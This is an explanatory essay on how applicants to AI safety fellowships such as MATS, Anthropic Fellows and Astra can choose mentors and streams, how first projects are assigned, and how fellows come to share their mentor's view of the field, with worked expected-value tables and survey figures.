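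Douglas advises applicants to form their own view of how good a mentor's research is and which subjects the mentor can help with. Supervising is a separate skill, and he thought the 2023 mentors were chosen far more for their research than for their mentoring. MATS later took former fellows' ratings into account, so the gap may have narrowed. MATS reports that fellows in winter 2023–24 rated mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and that 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme. A few mentors could still have had unhappy fellows despite the high average.

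Mentors' networks matter most to fellows who need advice from senior specialists. One commenter on Douglas's post thought that people balance research expertise and mentoring ability fairly well but overvalue connections and status, and that they should generally ignore status that doesn't come from excellent research. The winter 2026 account gives this view some support, because the contacts that helped the fellow who wrote it are available in any stream. That fellow avoided two dead ends by learning from other fellows over dinner that other researchers were already pursuing the same ideas.

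A reference is different because it comes from one person. The same fellow, who had no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author papers at highly rated conferences, concluded that earning a good reference was a far better use of the 12 weeks than applying for jobs. So a mentor's standing probably matters more to applicants with few credentials than the commenter's advice implies, though a famous mentor who barely knows a fellow's work can't write a very useful reference.

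Agendas also differ in how much computing they need. In winter 2026, MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for compute. The Team Shard fellow and a teammate asked for an extra $3,000, and a few fellows running reinforcement-learning experiments spent more than $40,000 over the three months. MATS has since doubled the weekly budget, but it is still well short of what those few fellows spent. Applicants interested in expensive experiments should ask whether earlier projects stayed within the budget and who paid when they didn't.

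### Ambitious projects and safe ones

The commenter who was sceptical of status also thought that the average undergraduate or new graduate student overvalues hard, ambitious projects. In the commenter's view, a good first project should teach skills that will be useful later and contribute at least a little to the field, but otherwise be almost as easy as possible. For example, a newcomer could replicate a paper and analyse more carefully what happens when the network's architecture changes. The commenter claimed that such unglamorous work can quickly make someone a world expert on a narrow subject. Applicants can take it as a good sign if a mentor suggests easy but instructive projects.

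Another commenter, who had made the opposite mistake, disagreed. This person argued that new graduate students at top computer science departments are too fond of straightforward projects. They often needed a paper to get in, so they had already done something simple with a fixed deadline and learned to look for similar projects. But the commenter conceded that many early MATS fellows had been too ambitious, and that readers of a post about choosing mentors might be too.

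After that concession, the two mainly disagree about who is asking for advice. Neither offered data, and the MATS intake has changed a lot since 2023. An applicant's own record is probably a better guide than either generalisation. An applicant who has finished several small projects has less to gain from another than one who has started three large projects and completed none. It makes sense to ask what a modest project would teach before marking the mentor down for lack of ambition.

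A third suggestion in the comments was that fellows should be able to explain their project to anyone else at MATS in about three minutes, including its motivation and what would count as success. If they can't, the project is probably too vague or too esoteric. An interpretability researcher replied that this would be bad advice in their field, where many good projects rest on a lot of existing theory and newcomers often explain them badly. Both points seem right. The test may still help applicants judge a stream, since an established mentor ought to be able to explain past projects briefly even when a newcomer can't.

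### Where applicants get their information

Douglas thinks the best source is people who have worked with the mentor, and he guesses that most would answer a short personal message containing specific questions. Applicants can ask who chose the project, how long messages went unanswered, or when the mentor first said that something was going wrong. "Was she a good mentor?" is less useful because people tend to say yes out of politeness. Second-hand impressions are less reliable but still useful to an applicant who can't reach a former fellow.

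Former fellows may hold back, particularly in writing, since many still depend on the mentor for references. *Evaluating Potential Mentors*, a list of questions for young scientists from the US National Institutes of Health, recommends approaching sensitive subjects indirectly and paying attention to word choice and body language. That favours a call over an email. Many of the questions overlap with Douglas's, such as whether the mentor lets people develop projects with limited guidance. One that Douglas leaves out is whether the mentor works in a "hot" field or a slower, less competitive one. This matters in a three-month fellowship because a rival group can publish the same result before the fellow has finished.

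Mentors will often answer applicants' questions, though they may not volunteer the information. The junior mentor who replied to Douglas said they planned to be in the MATS office regularly and were willing to review code, which more senior mentors might not have time for. Another commenter guessed that many mentors would share such details if asked, especially after deciding they wanted the applicant. MATS applicants now seem to rank streams before mentors make that decision, so they may have to ask earlier, when a busy mentor has less reason to reply.

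Published work is the easiest source to use and probably the best evidence of expertise, but it can give an outdated picture of a mentor's interests. One applicant to the summer 2024 cohort interviewed with 12 of the 40 mentors and was surprised that some were now interested in subjects unrelated to their earlier papers. In hindsight, the applicant had spent too long on the details of papers and not enough time thinking up research ideas, which mentors were more likely to want to discuss. Applicants may therefore learn more from an hour with a mentor's latest posts and talks than from rereading their best-known paper.

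Applicants and mentors both learn from interviews. Most of the applicant's interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and nine of the interviews were in a single week. Some mentors asked no questions and instead offered to answer the applicant's.

Applicants can't find out everything before they rank mentors. New mentors have no former fellows for applicants to ask. At least 45 of the 100 mentor places planned for summer 2026 had to go to people who hadn't mentored at MATS the previous summer, though some may have done so earlier. A mentor can also change jobs or run into a deadline halfway through the programme. Applicants don't know who their teammates will be, and those without research experience may not know how much direction they need. The winter 2026 fellow found relations between mentors and fellows very different from what they had expected, even though the placement went well.

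### What seems to drive the choice

Applicants might rank a stream highly because they believe in its agenda, because the mentor is well known, because they expect to get along with the mentor, or because they think they can get in. The published accounts mention all four reasons, but readers can't tell from them how much each one matters. Mentorship ratings don't help either, since fellows rate only the mentor they got, and only after they have chosen.

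The two later accounts suggest that the chance of admission strongly affects where people apply. The summer 2024 applicant answered selection questions for 13 mentors, a third of those available, which looks more like spreading risk than pursuing one agenda. The winter 2026 fellow recommends applying to several streams, even ones that don't feel like a great match. Both were admitted, so the record may be missing applicants who cared about one agenda and applied nowhere else.

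Reputation is hard to separate from agenda, because prominent researchers are often known for the agenda they lead. Personal fit and the chance of admission also tend to be related. Researchers could ask applicants to rate each stream on all four factors before they learn the result, then compare the ratings with their rankings. A better test would present applicants with invented streams, such as two with the same agenda but one led by a famous mentor and the other by an unknown one. Application data can help show how much the chance of admission matters, because people choose where to apply based on both what they want and what they think they can get, whereas an honest ranking should reflect only what they want.

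### Ranking and effort are separate decisions

Suppose an applicant values a place in stream A at 10, a place in stream B at 7, and getting no place at 0. Applying to stream A requires a 12-hour research task, like the one Neel Nanda sets, and there is a 5% chance that its mentor will want the applicant. Applying to stream B takes three hours, and the chance is 20%.

| | Value of a place | Chance | Hours | Expected value | Expected value per hour |
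|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A | 10 | 5% | 12 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Stream B | 7 | 20% | 3 | 1.4 | 0.47 |

An hour spent on B yields about 11 times as much expected value as an hour spent on A, and A would need a 56% chance of a place to match that. With 15 hours available, the applicant could apply to both or to five streams like B. If the streams decide independently, applying to both gives a 24% chance of a place and an expected value of 1.83, while five applications like B give a 67% chance and an expected value of 4.7. The real advantage would be smaller, because mentors look for similar things and an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others. The assumed chances are also generous, since only 12% to 16% of the people who got as far as applying to streams in summer 2026 received an offer from any of them.

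An applicant who has applied to both should still rank A first, even though B is more likely to accept them. The order matters only if both streams would accept them, which happens 1% of the time if the decisions are independent. Ranking A first then gives them 10 instead of 7. In every other case the result is the same, so the expected value is 1.83 with A first and 1.80 with B first. If B would accept everyone A would, the order would matter 5% of the time and the difference in expected value would grow to 0.15.

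This last step assumes that the match uses deferred acceptance, or another procedure that doesn't penalize applicants for ranking honestly, and that mentors ignore how applicants ranked them. MATS has not confirmed either assumption. If B filled its only place in the first round, putting A first would have an expected value of 0.5, compared with at least 1.4 for putting B first.

The table also assumes that an applicant either completes an application in full or skips it. That suits a fixed research task, but a written answer can always be polished further, so the applicant should consider how much the next hour adds. If the first three hours on A would give a 4% chance, they return 0.13 each, and the other nine return only about 0.01 each. The comparison should also leave out time spent on work that all streams share. MATS estimated in January 2026 that most people finished its general application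 in one to two hours, and they complete it only once, however many streams they add.

The scale should start from the value of whatever the applicant would do without a place. For somebody with a job offer worth 6, a place in A is worth only 4 more and a place in B only 1 more. A still ranks first, but B's advantage per hour falls from 11 times to four times. If the job is worth more than 7, the applicant should leave B off the list. The summer 2024 applicant spent 31 hours on MATS, received five offers and then took another opportunity. The time wasn't necessarily wasted, since the other opportunity may not have been certain when they applied, and they learned more about several research areas.

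## How the first project is set inside a stream

Fellows often accept a place in a stream without knowing what project they will work on. Some mentors choose a direction months before the fellow arrives, while others expect the fellow to spend several weeks finding one. Most MATS mentors explain their approach in a note on project selection, often only a sentence or two long. The note is worth reading because streams on similar subjects can give fellows very different amounts of choice.

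### How much fellows get to choose

Fellows have the least choice when the mentor assigns the direction. The mentors of one MATS empirical stream for autumn 2026, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, plan to do this, though they promise "significant tactical freedom". The fellow decides how to build the benchmark after the mentors have decided that the problem needs one. The autumn stream on scheming also has a fixed direction, but its mentors told applicants they didn't yet know exactly what the project would look like by September. Redwood Research assigns projects by default but will listen to pitches.

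Other mentors offer a list of projects. One at Google DeepMind proposes about five, and will consider a fellow's own idea if it is well argued, promising and close to the mentor's interests. Another puts fellows in teams of two or three on projects from a predefined list, and tells them not to expect to work on their own ideas. This mentor will probably present the list jointly with other DeepMind mentors and decide afterwards who supervises each project, so a fellow may not know on arrival who their main mentor will be either.

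Project lists can also change between the application and the first day. On her MATS page, Megan Kinniment, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives examples of projects that have interested her but warns that she may prefer others by the time the cohort starts. She discusses the options with fellows and lets them suggest their own. Choosing a stream for one project on its page is therefore risky.

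A third group of mentors negotiates the topic with fellows. In MATS's summer 2026 listing, Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, planned to explain the current state of his research, ask fellows what interested them, and aim to settle on a topic with them by week 2 at the latest. Stephen Casper's stream covers technical questions in AI governance, such as how to make openly downloadable models harder to misuse. According to the MATS page *Stephen Casper*, he refines ideas with fellows over several rounds and cares most about whether a project has a clear and good theory of impact. A mentor in MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* invites fellows to propose projects, tests the reasoning behind them, and aims to agree on one within two weeks.

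According to MATS, a London mentor in a more mathematical stream talks through a few projects with each fellow, then gives them time to work on each problem before they choose. That seems sensible for theoretical work, where a problem can sound appealing in conversation but leave the fellow with no way to start on it.

Fellows join ARC first, and ARC then pairs each of them with the mentor who best suits their skills and interests. The fellow and mentor agree on a project that serves ARC's research goals and takes account of the fellow's preferences. ARC tells applicants in MATS's autumn listing that most fellows will work on several projects and some will work with several mentors. An applicant who ranks ARC highly is therefore choosing its overall approach to explaining neural networks and leaving the choice of mentor largely to ARC.

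In the most open streams, fellows look for their own first project. The biosecurity mentor with a single fellow, for example, suggests that the fellow could explore several projects in the first week before picking one. Team Shard leaves much more of the search to its fellows, according to one of them.

Applicants who want independence should work out whether they mean choosing the topic or controlling the work, because a stream may offer more of one than the other. The DeepMind mentor who offers five projects is hands-off once the fellow has picked one, expects the fellow to own it fully, and wants any suggestions treated as advice. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability mentor, talks through project ideas with his fellows but likes to stay closely involved, and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach somebody to execute quickly. His fellows may have more influence over the topic than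 the DeepMind mentor's fellows do, but less over what to do next.

An invitation to pitch a project may also offer less freedom than it appears to. The mentor decides, and a newcomer's first idea has to compete with projects the mentor has been thinking about for months. Anyone who hopes to bring their own project would do well to raise it at the interview, so they can find out before joining if the mentor isn't interested.

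### How the megastream assigns projects

The summer 2026 megastream combined several of these arrangements. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* describes the procedure:

1. An applicant applies once to the whole pool, and can name preferred mentors.
2. At the start of the programme, Anthropic runs a pitch session. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere present projects they would like to work on. Fellows can pitch projects too.
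3. Fellows have about a week to try projects and "derisk" them, which means looking for problems that would sink a project before they commit to it.
4. Fellows submit their preferences.
5. From week 2, each fellow has a project, and the researcher who pitched it becomes the primary mentor. Other supervisors can join as co-mentors.

The primary mentor makes the main decisions at key milestones and is the first person fellows go to for advice, although some co-mentors are just as involved.

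In most streams the fellow picks a mentor and then finds a project. Here, the project determines the mentor. A fellow has to accept whoever pitched the project they want, and can work with a particular researcher only by preferring one of that researcher's projects. During the trial week, before submitting their preferences, fellows can see how quickly and how usefully each researcher answers questions. An ordinary applicant has to learn this from former fellows.

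If a fair trial takes two or three days, a fellow can test at most two or three projects in a week, after hearing dozens of pitches. Fellows therefore choose which projects to test based on a brief presentation, and perhaps on how famous the presenter is. The procedure also favors fellows who can set up an experiment fast. The stream asks for people who can "run a lot of experiments quickly", and someone who needs four days to get the code working will have much less to go on when submitting preferences. MATS doesn't explain how the stream decides who gets a project when several fellows want it.

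Applicants can't research all of their possible mentors in advance either. Despite the megastream's name, all 13 mentors on its page work at Anthropic, so fellows could end up with a primary mentor from Redwood or OpenAI who wasn't listed. By autumn 2026, MATS was calling the pool the "Anthropic Stream". The description still includes the pitch session, the trial week and the assignment in week 2, but it no longer mentions pitches from other organisations or a chance to name preferred mentors.

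### Anthropic Fellows and Astra

Anthropic's own fellowship works similarly over a longer period. According to Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas to fellows, who choose a project and work closely with their mentors to shape it. The four-month projects are empirical and fit Anthropic's research priorities. Anthropic's posting for cohorts from July 2026 onwards refers to "project selection & mentor matching" but gives no timetable for it and doesn't mention a trial week.

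That posting names 15 potential mentors, nine of whom also appear on the megastream's page, so someone who hopes to work with, say, Ethan Perez or Sam Bowman can apply through either. The Anthropic fellowship is five to seven weeks longer than the main MATS programme, which could matter a lot for finishing a paper, though MATS fellows can get more time through the extension. Anthropic's first cohort had even longer, at six months, and was due to go through project selection and matching in March 2025. Anthropic aimed for every fellow in that cohort to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

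The figures on papers don't show whether the shorter programme made this harder. The July posting reports that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers, while the current page reports that over 65% of all fellows have published work. Some of the papers produced may not have been published, and some recent fellows may still be writing theirs.

In Astra's empirical stream, Constellation pairs fellows with mentors at the start of the programme. The host organisation then pitches projects, and the fellow and mentor choose one together. Fellows can compare projects within one organisation but, unlike in the megastream, can't compare mentors across several. Being paired with a mentor first suits fellows who care more about their supervisor than their topic.

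Most fellows in Astra's strategy and governance stream work on topics related to their mentor's priorities. Only a small number will work independently, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, so newcomers should probably expect to work with a mentor.

The best available timetable for Astra comes from a scholarship site's repost of an earlier call, so it deserves some caution. Opportunities for Youth's *Constellation Astra Fellowship 2026* (2025) describes two weeks in which mentors present ideas and fellows scope their projects, followed by research until about week 12. The cohort that began in January 2026 had a three-month main phase, but Astra now lasts five months, so Constellation may have changed the schedule.

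The table compares these arrangements. Most of the last column is inferred from how projects begin, because the programmes publish little about what happens when a project fails.

| Arrangement | Who proposes the project | When the topic is fixed | Mentors a fellow can sample | If the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned direction (defensive cybersecurity) | The mentors | Before or soon after arrival | Those in the stream | Probably another project in the same direction |
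| Choice from a list (DeepMind, Kinniment) | The mentor, sometimes the fellow | After discussion, probably in the early weeks | Usually one; perhaps several at DeepMind | Probably another project from the list |
| Negotiated topic (Demski) | Both | By week 2 | One | A new negotiation with the same mentor |
| Pairing after admission (ARC) | The mentor and fellow, within ARC's goals | After pairing | One at first, sometimes more later | Another ARC project, which most fellows take on anyway |
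| Open exploration (Team Shard) | Often the fellow | Around week 5, in one account | The team's two mentors | Cheap in the early weeks, costly later |
| Megastream | Mostly mentors; fellows may pitch | Week 2 | Dozens by pitch, a few by trial | Possibly a new mentor as well as a new project |
| Anthropic Fellows | Mentors | During matching | Those who pitch | Unclear, but with four months to recover |
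| Astra, empirical | The host organisation | After pairing and pitches | One mentor, plus others at the host | Probably another project at the same host |

### Five weeks of exploration on Team Shard

The winter 2026 fellow on Team Shard spent about five of the 12 weeks exploring. The team ran small experiments to see whether an idea would fail, and looked for a project that excited them. The mentors explicitly encouraged fellows to pursue their own ideas. As far as this fellow could tell, most other teams spent zero to two weeks looking at one or two projects before starting work.

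This is one person's estimate, drawn from conversations rather than a survey. It fits other mentors' stated plans. Demski, the megastream and the founding mentor all aim to have a project by about week 2, and MATS (2026) told applicants that fellows typically scope their projects with their mentor in the early weeks. But research plans slip, and a fellow who officially settled on a topic in week 2 may well have been looking for a new one in week 4.

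On their recruitment page, Turner and Cloud quote a former fellow who found it "easy and low-risk to have lots of ideas, pivot frequently". Another writes that Cloud took their ideas seriously, and a third that Turner encouraged them to develop their own. Mentors choose flattering quotations, but these match the winter fellow's account of how the team works. The page also lists successful papers, including one that received a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. So fellows can explore on Team Shard and still publish, though the list doesn't show how many did or how long they explored first.

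Turner meets each fellow for about 45 minutes a week and expects fellows to work things out mostly on their own between meetings. Five weeks of exploration may therefore include only about five full discussions of where to go next. A fellow who explores for one week gets only one, which is a weak basis for abandoning an idea or committing to it.

Money can make each of those weeks more productive. The winter fellow ran experiments overnight at first, then realised that 32 graphics processors do as much computing in half an hour as two do in eight hours. Using more processors at once meant that results arrived before lunch instead of the next morning. The fellow also tried running four serious experiments at once with help from AI coding tools, but couldn't keep track of everything and found critical logical flaws in all four. Two at a time was manageable, and fellows in a trial week may run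 into the same limit.

### Time to explore and time to finish

Each week a fellow spends looking for a project leaves one less week to carry it out. But a fellow who commits too early may lose a month to a project that was never going to work. Neel Nanda avoids part of this problem by holding his exploration phase before the 12 weeks begin, but most streams have to fit both the search and the project into the main programme.

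This example uses invented numbers to compare the two risks. Suppose a sound project takes eight weeks to finish. A fellow who starts an unsound one without testing it takes four weeks to discover the problem, whereas a one-week test would reveal it. Half of a newcomer's ideas are sound, compared with nine in ten projects that a mentor has checked. A fellow who tests ideas starts only those that pass, and the test week is in addition to the eight.

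| Approach | Chance of finishing in 12 weeks | Chance of finishing in 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Start at once on an untested idea | 75% | 50% |
| Test ideas for a week each, then start | 94% | 75% |
| Start at once on a project the mentor has checked | 99% | 90% |

With 12 weeks, the first fellow has time for two attempts, and the chance that both fail is one in four. The second fellow can test four ideas and still have eight weeks left. With 10 weeks, the first fellow gets one attempt and the second gets two tests. The 10-week column also applies to a 12-week programme if the project needs ten weeks instead of eight, so an ambitious project leaves much less time to explore.

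Testing an idea first clearly beats committing to it immediately, at least when a week is enough to expose a bad one. In practice, a quick test will miss some problems and rule out some good ideas. The table also suggests that a mentor's list can replace much of the exploration, since the mentor has already done some of the testing. This helps explain why mentors with only 10 or 12 weeks like to arrive with projects ready. The list only helps in this way if the mentor has actually checked the projects, and an applicant can ask what the mentor has already tried.

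Besides finishing a first project, a fellow also needs to practice choosing research questions and dropping them. A fellow who starts with a checked project may publish sooner but get much less of this practice than one who tests four ideas and rejects three. The fourth idea may also be better than anything on the mentor's list.

Most MATS fellows continue into the extension, so they can work on a project for longer than the 12-week main programme. The winter fellow and a teammate submitted their paper to NeurIPS after the main programme ended, and the fellow then planned to spend part of the extension looking for stronger results to add. MATS reports that even megastream fellows, who have a project from week 2, frequently receive further funding and mentorship to complete it. Many fellows therefore seem not to finish their project within the main programme, regardless of how it began.

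MATS decides whether to extend a fellow based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two programme milestones. The first milestone is the Research Plan, due mid-programme. In a 12-week programme, a fellow who explores for five weeks has about a week left to write it. In the current 10-week cohort, five weeks of exploration would take up half the programme and last until the plan is due.

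Long exploration therefore makes most sense for people who can stay for the extension and want to learn how to choose problems. Someone who needs a paper and has to return to a job or degree after 10 weeks has good reason to prefer a mentor with a checked list of projects.

### Changing project or mentor

Fellows can change projects fairly easily in some streams. At ARC, working on several projects is normal, and on Team Shard, dropping ideas is part of the method. The mentors of an autumn stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens want fellows who are happy to change course in response to findings. Fellows on a team project have less freedom, because leaving would mean more work for one or two colleagues.

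It is less clear what happens when a fellow wants a different mentor. MATS mentions no procedure for changing streams in its guidance to applicants, and no one seems to have published how many fellows have done so. Switching is presumably possible in serious cases, but the new mentor would need a suitable project and enough time, and mentor time is MATS's scarcest resource.

In the megastream, the primary mentor is the person who pitched the project, so a fellow who drops the project may also have to find a new mentor, unless the current one has a second idea or a co-mentor takes over. But the fellow has already met dozens of possible new mentors, unlike most fellows in ordinary streams.

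A late change of mentor could also hurt an application for the extension. A mentor who takes on a fellow in week 8 of 12 has only a month to decide whether to endorse them, and has seen none of their earlier work. If the problem is the project rather than the relationship, it is probably safer to ask the current mentor early for a new project. Applicants can find out how a mentor is likely to respond by asking former fellows what the mentor did the last time a project failed.

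## How quickly fellows take up their mentor's view of the field

No published study appears to have tracked alignment fellows' beliefs before, during and after a programme. MATS has surveyed fellows at the start and end of its programme, but its published questions cover skills, contacts and career obstacles, not which risks fellows take most seriously or whether they agree with their mentor. Nobody can therefore say how long a typical fellow takes to adopt the mentor's framing, or whether most ever do. The available evidence is mostly about how a mentor could pass on a framing and what else in the programme competes with it.

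### Separating attraction from influence

A fellow who agrees with the mentor in week 12 may have agreed before applying. This came up when a reader of the MATS winter 2023–24 retrospective noticed that the employers fellows most wanted to see at a careers fair were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS replied in part that fellows seemed to prefer continuing their current agenda, perhaps simply because they had competed hard to work on it. The reader suspected that causation ran both ways, with some people choosing an agenda because they hoped to work at those companies.

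The same exchange illustrates the problem. Mentors rated how strongly each fellow was motivated by reducing AI risk. Of the fellows who scored 5 out of 10 or lower, 63% had a mentor at one of the companies building the largest models, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or higher. MATS suggested that these mentors judged more strictly or started with less motivated fellows, and thought both were probably true. The fellows' motivation could also have changed under those mentors. One rating per fellow isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

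To measure a mentor's influence, researchers would need to record applicants' views before they start working with the mentor, ask the mentor the same questions, and ask the fellows again later. Suppose they ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much a useful method counts as progress if nobody can explain why it works. Neel Nanda and ARC would probably give different answers. The averages below are invented.

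| Stream | Mentor's answer | Fellows at application | Fellows at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | +2 |

Fellows in stream 1 moved least, but researchers who surveyed fellows only at the end would find them in perfect agreement with their mentor. Fellows in stream 2 moved three points, while those in stream 3, who started from the same place, moved two points in the same direction, away from their own mentor. Most of the change in stream 2 therefore probably came from something other than the mentor, such as conversations with peers or a paper that everybody read. That leaves only about one point as the effect of having one mentor instead of the other.

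Applicants may start absorbing a mentor's views as soon as they read the mentor's papers, so the timing of the first questionnaire matters. MATS's general application now comes before applicants choose streams, so it would be a convenient time to ask. But applicants have a reason to write what selectors want to read, so the answers would need to be hidden from selectors and mentors. To measure how quickly fellows' views change, and not only how much, researchers would need more than two rounds of questions, perhaps in weeks 1, 4 and 10 and again a year later.

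The people on a mentor's waiting list would make a useful comparison group because they and the mentor wanted to work together, but they were never supervised. In summer 2026 there were 63 people on the waiting list. Sample size would still be a problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers need about 64 people in each group, which a whole MATS cohort would barely provide. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 in each.

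Anyone studying this would also have to find out whether fellows have thought their views through or are deferring to their mentor. They could ask each fellow for the best objection to the mentor's agenda and what evidence would make the fellow abandon it. A fellow who shares the mentor's conclusion but can't answer either question is probably deferring.

Before reading the mentor's work closely, an applicant can write a page on which risks matter most and why, then reread it halfway through the programme to get a rough sense of how their views have changed. The page can't show what caused a change, but it is more reliable than memory.

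### How a mentor's framing reaches a fellow

Mentors shape a fellow's view of the field most obviously through the choice of topic. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows told MATS they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter had been assigned a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. So around three-quarters worked on a question their mentor had at least partly set. A fellow who spends ten weeks testing whether a monitor can catch a model committing sabotage gets a lot of practice thinking about AI risk as sabotage. The fellow doesn't have to agree that sabotage is the main danger, but has little time to study the alternatives.

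Mentors also influence what fellows read. Before the summer 2023 research phase, MATS offered everyone a general alignment course with four discussion sessions. About 25% of fellows attended none of them and about 15% attended all four. MATS thought attendance was low because many mentors had set their own reading and some had told fellows to give the course low priority.

Neel Nanda's training phase for winter 2023–24 was more elaborate. According to MATS, trainees watched him do research live, attended his lectures, read key interpretability papers together, and discussed whether mechanistic interpretability, his own field, was useful. Trainees could therefore learn a lot from one mentor within a month, including some of the arguments against his agenda.

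Once the research starts, weekly feedback probably matters more than any reading list. A mentor who gets excited about one result and passes over another is teaching the fellow what counts as progress, even if neither notices. One fellow in winter 2023–24 said of the mentor's advice on research directions, "I would have done waaaaay less valuable research on my own". The fellow may well be right, but was presumably judging value by standards partly learned from the mentor. Self-ratings of taste are hard to interpret for the same reason. Not every mentor passes on much of a view of the field. Another fellow in the same cohort had a mentor who wanted coding and no discussion of high-level questions.

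Fellows have to put a framing in writing in their Research Plan. MATS asked its summer 2024 cohort for two to five pages and estimated that the plan would take five to eight hours (*Research Plan*, 2024). Fellows had to describe a threat model and a theory of change, and justify why they had chosen the project "in consultation with your mentor". If the plan is due in week 5, a fellow who gets the median two hours a week of a mentor's time has had about ten hours with the mentor by then. That is very little time to form an independent view of how AI might cause a catastrophe, and the fellow can borrow the mentor's view instead.

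The instructions also gave fellows a reason to keep doubts about the agenda to themselves. MATS told them to assume their mentor would read the plan and consider it when evaluating them, and said the mentor's assessment was the main criterion for the extension. It modelled the plan on an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, partly so that fellows would learn to explain the importance of their work "persuasively and tactfully". This is useful practice, but it means fellows argue for the agenda before they have had much chance to question it.

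MATS wanted fellows to think critically and gave credit for it. Theory of change was worth 40 of the 100 points, and graders looked for key assumptions, uncertainties and ways the research could fail or do harm. A fellow could score well by describing the agenda's weak points honestly, but did not have to compare the agenda with a rival one. The recommended reading came from a range of researchers, though much of it concerned misaligned AI seeking power, so a fellow in a hurry might adopt the field's common picture of the risk instead of the mentor's.

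Finally, fellows need a reference. If MATS's figures for the extension all describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply for it, so nearly everyone needs the mentor's endorsement within weeks of arriving. References also matter outside the extension. In its analysis of applications, MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type. Needing a reference probably affects what fellows say more than what they believe. A fellow can agree with the mentor in every meeting and remain unconvinced, which is another reason to keep any survey of fellows' views away from mentors.

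### What competes with the mentor

In a 2023 post answering criticisms of programmes like its own, MATS listed the concern that fellows might defer to their mentors and fail to examine important assumptions, which would make the whole field's thinking worse. MATS said it told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how their mentor thinks without treating the mentor's conclusions as settled.

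MATS's main remedy for fellows adopting their mentor's view was contact with other fellows, whom it said they see far more than their mentors. Fellows usually shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix streams in housing and discussion groups. A fellow working on AI control might therefore hear the mentor's framing from officemates all day, then defend it at dinner to someone who studies agent foundations. Mixing streams only helps if the fellows in them disagree. In winter 2023–24, 44% of fellows were working on interpretability, so many with different mentors must still have shared a broad approach.

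MATS reported that several fellows switched mentors during the programme when their research interests diverged from their mentor's. It didn't give an exact number or say why their interests had diverged, but these cases at least show that not every fellow adopts their mentor's agenda.

Seminars were supposed to expose fellows to opposing views. MATS held 23 in summer 2023, but attendance was low, so it cut the number to 12 the following winter. Fellows rated the winter seminars 6.8 out of 10 on average. MATS defined a 10 as "It significantly updated your research interests or priorities", which is about the closest its published surveys come to measuring whether fellows changed their minds. But a 1 meant "not worth attending", so a 7 could mean either that a seminar modestly changed a fellow's views or that it was useful without changing them. The surveys were also optional.

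MATS had less success with discussion groups on strategy. In winter 2023–24 it ran seven weekly sessions on questions such as how hard alignment is and how to prioritise safety research, and expected fellows to attend unless they opted out. The median fellow went to four. About half wanted fewer sessions, and another 6% wanted many fewer. One fellow said the reading and discussion took about half a day, which was hard to spare as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the groups opt-in. That was a reasonable response to the feedback, but fellows who have never questioned their stream's assumptions may be the least likely to sign up.

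Research managers can also counterbalance the mentor's view. One fellow said their manager encouraged them to think about theory of change and the motivation for their research direction. Another valued having a perspective on the research other than the mentor's. But managers can also help convey the mentor's framing. One mentor was glad that the manager's weekly meetings provided another chance to check whether the fellow understood "the bigger picture", because they could then address any doubts or dissatisfaction at the next meeting.

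MATS also separates support from evaluation less than it used to. Research managers report to mentors, and the community manager mainly deals with wellbeing and personal conflicts, so a fellow who has doubts about the agenda has less access to confidential advice from staff than before. Peers therefore probably matter more.

### What the surveys measured

In the summer 2023 survey, 61% of fellows said at least half of the value they got from MATS came from their mentor. MATS changed the question for winter 2023–24, so the 38% who then called mentorship the most valuable part don't indicate a decline. Of the 61 people who answered the winter survey, 15 didn't name a most valuable part. If the 38% is a share of those 61 people, about 23 fellows chose mentorship, or half of those who picked something.

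Neither figure is much use for measuring uptake. Fellows valued their mentors for debugging, introductions, and access to models and computing, none of which requires the fellow to adopt the mentor's view. One result from summer 2023 even points the other way. Among fellows who rated their mentors similarly, those who credited mentorship with less of the programme's value reported more improvement in developing a theory of change. MATS took this as a sign that support staff and other parts of the programme were helping fellows with this. It's also possible that fellows who like to work things out for themselves give their mentors less credit. Both explanations are tentative because there were at most 60 respondents.

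The self-ratings from winter 2023–24 come closest to a before-and-after measurement. Fellows rated themselves at the start and again at the end, without seeing their earlier answers. For taste, MATS asked how well they could independently change research direction, from needing significant guidance (1) to being able to lead a team (10). Ratings for theory of change rose by an average of 1.25 points on a 10-point scale, where 5 meant having a rough idea of the risks and 10 meant that a strongly developed theory informed their current research.

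A fellow could honestly go from 5 to 8 on the second question after memorising the mentor's theory, or after spending the programme criticising it and building a better one. A fellow who found a serious flaw in the mentor's argument might even give a lower rating at the end. MATS suggested that some ratings of technical depth and breadth fell because fellows realised they had understood less than they thought.

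The breadth rating rose the most. MATS defined a 10 as being able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" for any major alignment organisation, meaning that its researchers would consider the fellow fluent in their agenda. Passing requires understanding a view but not holding it, so the rating comes close to measuring whether fellows "download", separately from whether they defer. Fellows apparently felt that they had learned a lot about agendas other than their mentor's, which suggests that they weren't hearing only one side. But they were guessing how they would do, and nobody seems to have given them the test. MATS could fairly easily test them by asking them to defend another stream's agenda and having that stream's mentor mark the answers blind.

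MATS has also compared mentors' ratings of fellows with reviewers' scores for their Research Plans. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (both abbreviations refer to the Research Plan) reports rank correlations of 0.23 in winter 2024–25 (72 fellows), 0.11 in summer 2025 (98) and 0.06 in winter 2026 (86). It describes the agreement as declining, but with groups this small, each figure has a margin of error of at least 0.2, so the decline could easily be chance. The average correlation, weighted by cohort size, is very weak, at about 0.13.

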